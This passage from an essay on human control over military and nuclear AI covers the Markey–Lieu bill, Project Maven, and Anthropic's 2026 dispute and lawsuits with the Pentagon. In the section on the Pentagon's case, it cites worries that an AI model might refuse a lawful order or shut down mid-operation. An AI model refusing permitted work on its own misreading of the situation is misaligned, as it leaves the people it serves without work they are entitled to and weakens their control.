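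The bill would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapon system not subject to "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It adopted the campaigners' own standard and defined it as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. An official who violates such a spending ban breaks the law, and Congress has auditors who can trace the spending.

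Guerra (2025) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch. The spending ban was narrower. It covered launching and targeting, so the bill would not have restricted warning software, such as a program that filters satellite signals.

The bill never became law, but Congress put a statement of policy into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Under this policy, AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is something a person must physically do, such as turning a key. Unlike the bill, the statement contains no spending ban or standard of meaningful control, and it does not cover the choice of targets. It covers the execution of a president's decision, where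 a human role is already firmly established, but not the information that leads to the decision.

According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a White House rule goes further by forbidding federal agencies to use AI meant to remove the human "in the loop", whether in informing a president's nuclear decisions or in executing them. The Biden administration issued the rule in October 2024, and any president can withdraw it. An act of Congress therefore protects human control over carrying out a launch, while a revocable rule protects it over the warnings that inform the decision, which is the reverse of what campaigners would want. The rule also applies to what an AI system is *intended* to do, so a filter designed to help analysts could in practice replace them without breaking it.

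Events at the Pentagon in 2026 support Kimball's complaint about changeable policies. For more than a decade, its directive on autonomous weapons had required designs that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Defense Department memo on AI "apparently" removed this requirement. "Apparently" is a fair hedge, because a memo that sets priorities does not necessarily repeal a directive. But officers who have to reconcile the two will probably give more weight to the newer memo, which calls for American "Military AI Dominance".

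Guerra also thinks a law on human oversight could serve as a confidence-building measure with China and lead to deeper talks on nuclear safeguards. This is plausible up to a point, because Chinese officials can read an American statute and know that a president cannot repeal one alone. But they cannot see whether STRATCOM obeys it, and the 2024 statement of policy is too vague to reassure them much.

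A firmer law might also have changed the outcome of a case like Clifford Johnson's in the 1980s. Johnson had to argue that the Constitution bars a president from leaving a nuclear launch to a computer. With a statute like the Markey–Lieu bill, his lawyer could have cited a specific prohibition, but the evidence that the government was violating it would still have been secret.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

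Armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies, so companies can set limits earlier than legislators. The first large test came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested after discovering that the company was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), they did not want Google to be in the business of war and feared that its software could contribute to battlefield deaths.

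In an open letter supporting the employees, ICRAC asked Google to leave Maven and to back a treaty against autonomous weapons. More than a thousand academics signed it. Lucy Suchman, who had helped found CPSR 36 years earlier, wrote it with two others. Maven was a decision-support system, so ICRAC was objecting to software that the campaign's proposed treaty would not have covered.

Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Defence officials criticised the company for refusing to help its own country's military while it kept working in China. Bloomberg Government reports that the dispute set back the Pentagon's plans for AI and drew attention to how much the department depended on technology workers.

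Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and the military has since used the system in Iraq, Syria, Venezuela and Iran and in connection with the war in Ukraine, according to City News Service. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The protest changed who built Maven and gave campaigners a famous example, but it did not stop the system.

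### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The second test involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Claude was then the only AI model used in a number of the Pentagon's classified systems. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) puts it. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

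Its chief executive explained the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons because today's AI was not reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, and he called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

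This position is closer to Arkin's moratorium than to the campaigners' proposed ban, because better software would remove Amodei's objection but not the objection based on dignity. His exceptions also did not cover decision support. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the jobs Claude was already doing for the military, including the kinds of work that campaigners worry about in Gaza and Iran. He did not mention nuclear command in either exception.

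The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

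OpenAI published part of its contract, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because this limit depends on the government's own rules, the contract may restrict very little if the January memo did remove the requirement for human judgement.

The government had a stronger case than its threats suggested. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces behave. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes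 military decisions. The weakness in the government's case is that existing law contains very little specifically on autonomous weapons, so a contract for "any lawful use" could include most of what campaigners want to prohibit.

Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might fail in the middle of an operation, and this practical argument later persuaded a court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models "shutting down unexpectedly". A commander has reason to fear software that might refuse a lawful order because it misreads the situation. The usual remedy would be to buy a different product. A supply-chain designation goes further, because it also discourages the Pentagon's other contractors from dealing with the company.

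### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, and the two cases have so far had opposite results. In March a federal court temporarily blocked one designation as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The order still allowed the Pentagon to choose other suppliers. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government again, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found signs of retaliation against a critic rather than evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model.

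Despite the ruling, the undersecretary Emil Michael announced in September that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its industrial suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to designate the company after it refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

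Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

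The Pentagon has not waited for the court case to end. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If they kept to that schedule, replacing the supplier took about seven months. The case still matters to campaigners as a precedent. If the September ruling stands, a company that adopts even part of what they ask for could lose its military contracts and many of its defence-industry customers.

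### What campaigners made of it

Employees at other companies supported Anthropic. Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging their executives to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". A second letter, from unions and activist groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asked those companies to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. Bloomberg Government also quotes General Shanahan, who ran Maven during the Google protest but sided with Anthropic on autonomous weapons. He wrote that no large language model "in its current form" belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

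On 5 March, figures from national security, business, technology and civil society wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees to express "serious concern" about using the supply-chain law against Anthropic. Their letter appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signatories could oppose the punishment without agreeing on autonomous weapons, which helps explain the breadth of the group.

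NGOs were more divided about the company itself. The Institute for Human Rights and Business thought Anthropic deserved praise for insisting on a debate (*Anthropic's line in the sand*). Stop Killer Robots was much more critical. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, called the company's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration", and the coalition found Anthropic's existing military work already alarming. Adding to that concern, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

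Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute used the dispute to call for legal limits. Human Rights Watch urged governments at the CCW expert group's meeting in Geneva that week to respond to the Pentagon's decision by strengthening the draft text. On 27 February, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, commended both Anthropic and OpenAI, but added in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that people should not have to rely on a company's own rules for their safety and freedoms. He wanted the limits written into American law and a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. His praise for OpenAI soon seemed outdated, because the company's agreement with the Pentagon became public at almost the same time.

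The arms control researcher Oliver Meier makes the most thorough case against relying on companies in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026). He wrote it after Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to Pope Leo's encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May. Meier had hoped for a warning like those some Manhattan Project scientists gave after building the first atomic bombs. Instead, Olah said that money, geopolitics, ambition and pride sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside the companies would have to insist on it. Olah did not mention war, although the encyclical discusses autonomous weapons and the growing risk of nuclear war. Meier points out that Anthropic supported the American war against Iran despite its quarrel with the Pentagon, and suggests it may have wanted to win back military business. He concludes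 that governments and international organisations must impose the rules.

A seven-minute speech is weak evidence about a whole industry, and Meier concedes that Olah had little time. Olah's remark about incentives supports Meier's conclusion, because it amounts to an insider's admission that companies need outside pressure. What companies have done is more persuasive evidence. Google dropped its promise on weapons, and OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic loosened its general safety policy on 24 February, during the dispute. According to Opinio Juris, the company had originally pledged to stop training new models until it could guarantee safety measures in advance, and the new version is worded more broadly. That policy did not concern weapons, but the change shows how easily a company can revise a limit that only it controls.

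Meier's remedy is also difficult, because the government in this dispute demanded the removal of the limits and punished the company that kept them. He therefore places particular hope in legislators, who would have to overrule the executive. The US Congress could have done that on nuclear weapons by passing the Markey–Lieu bill, but it passed a statement of policy instead.
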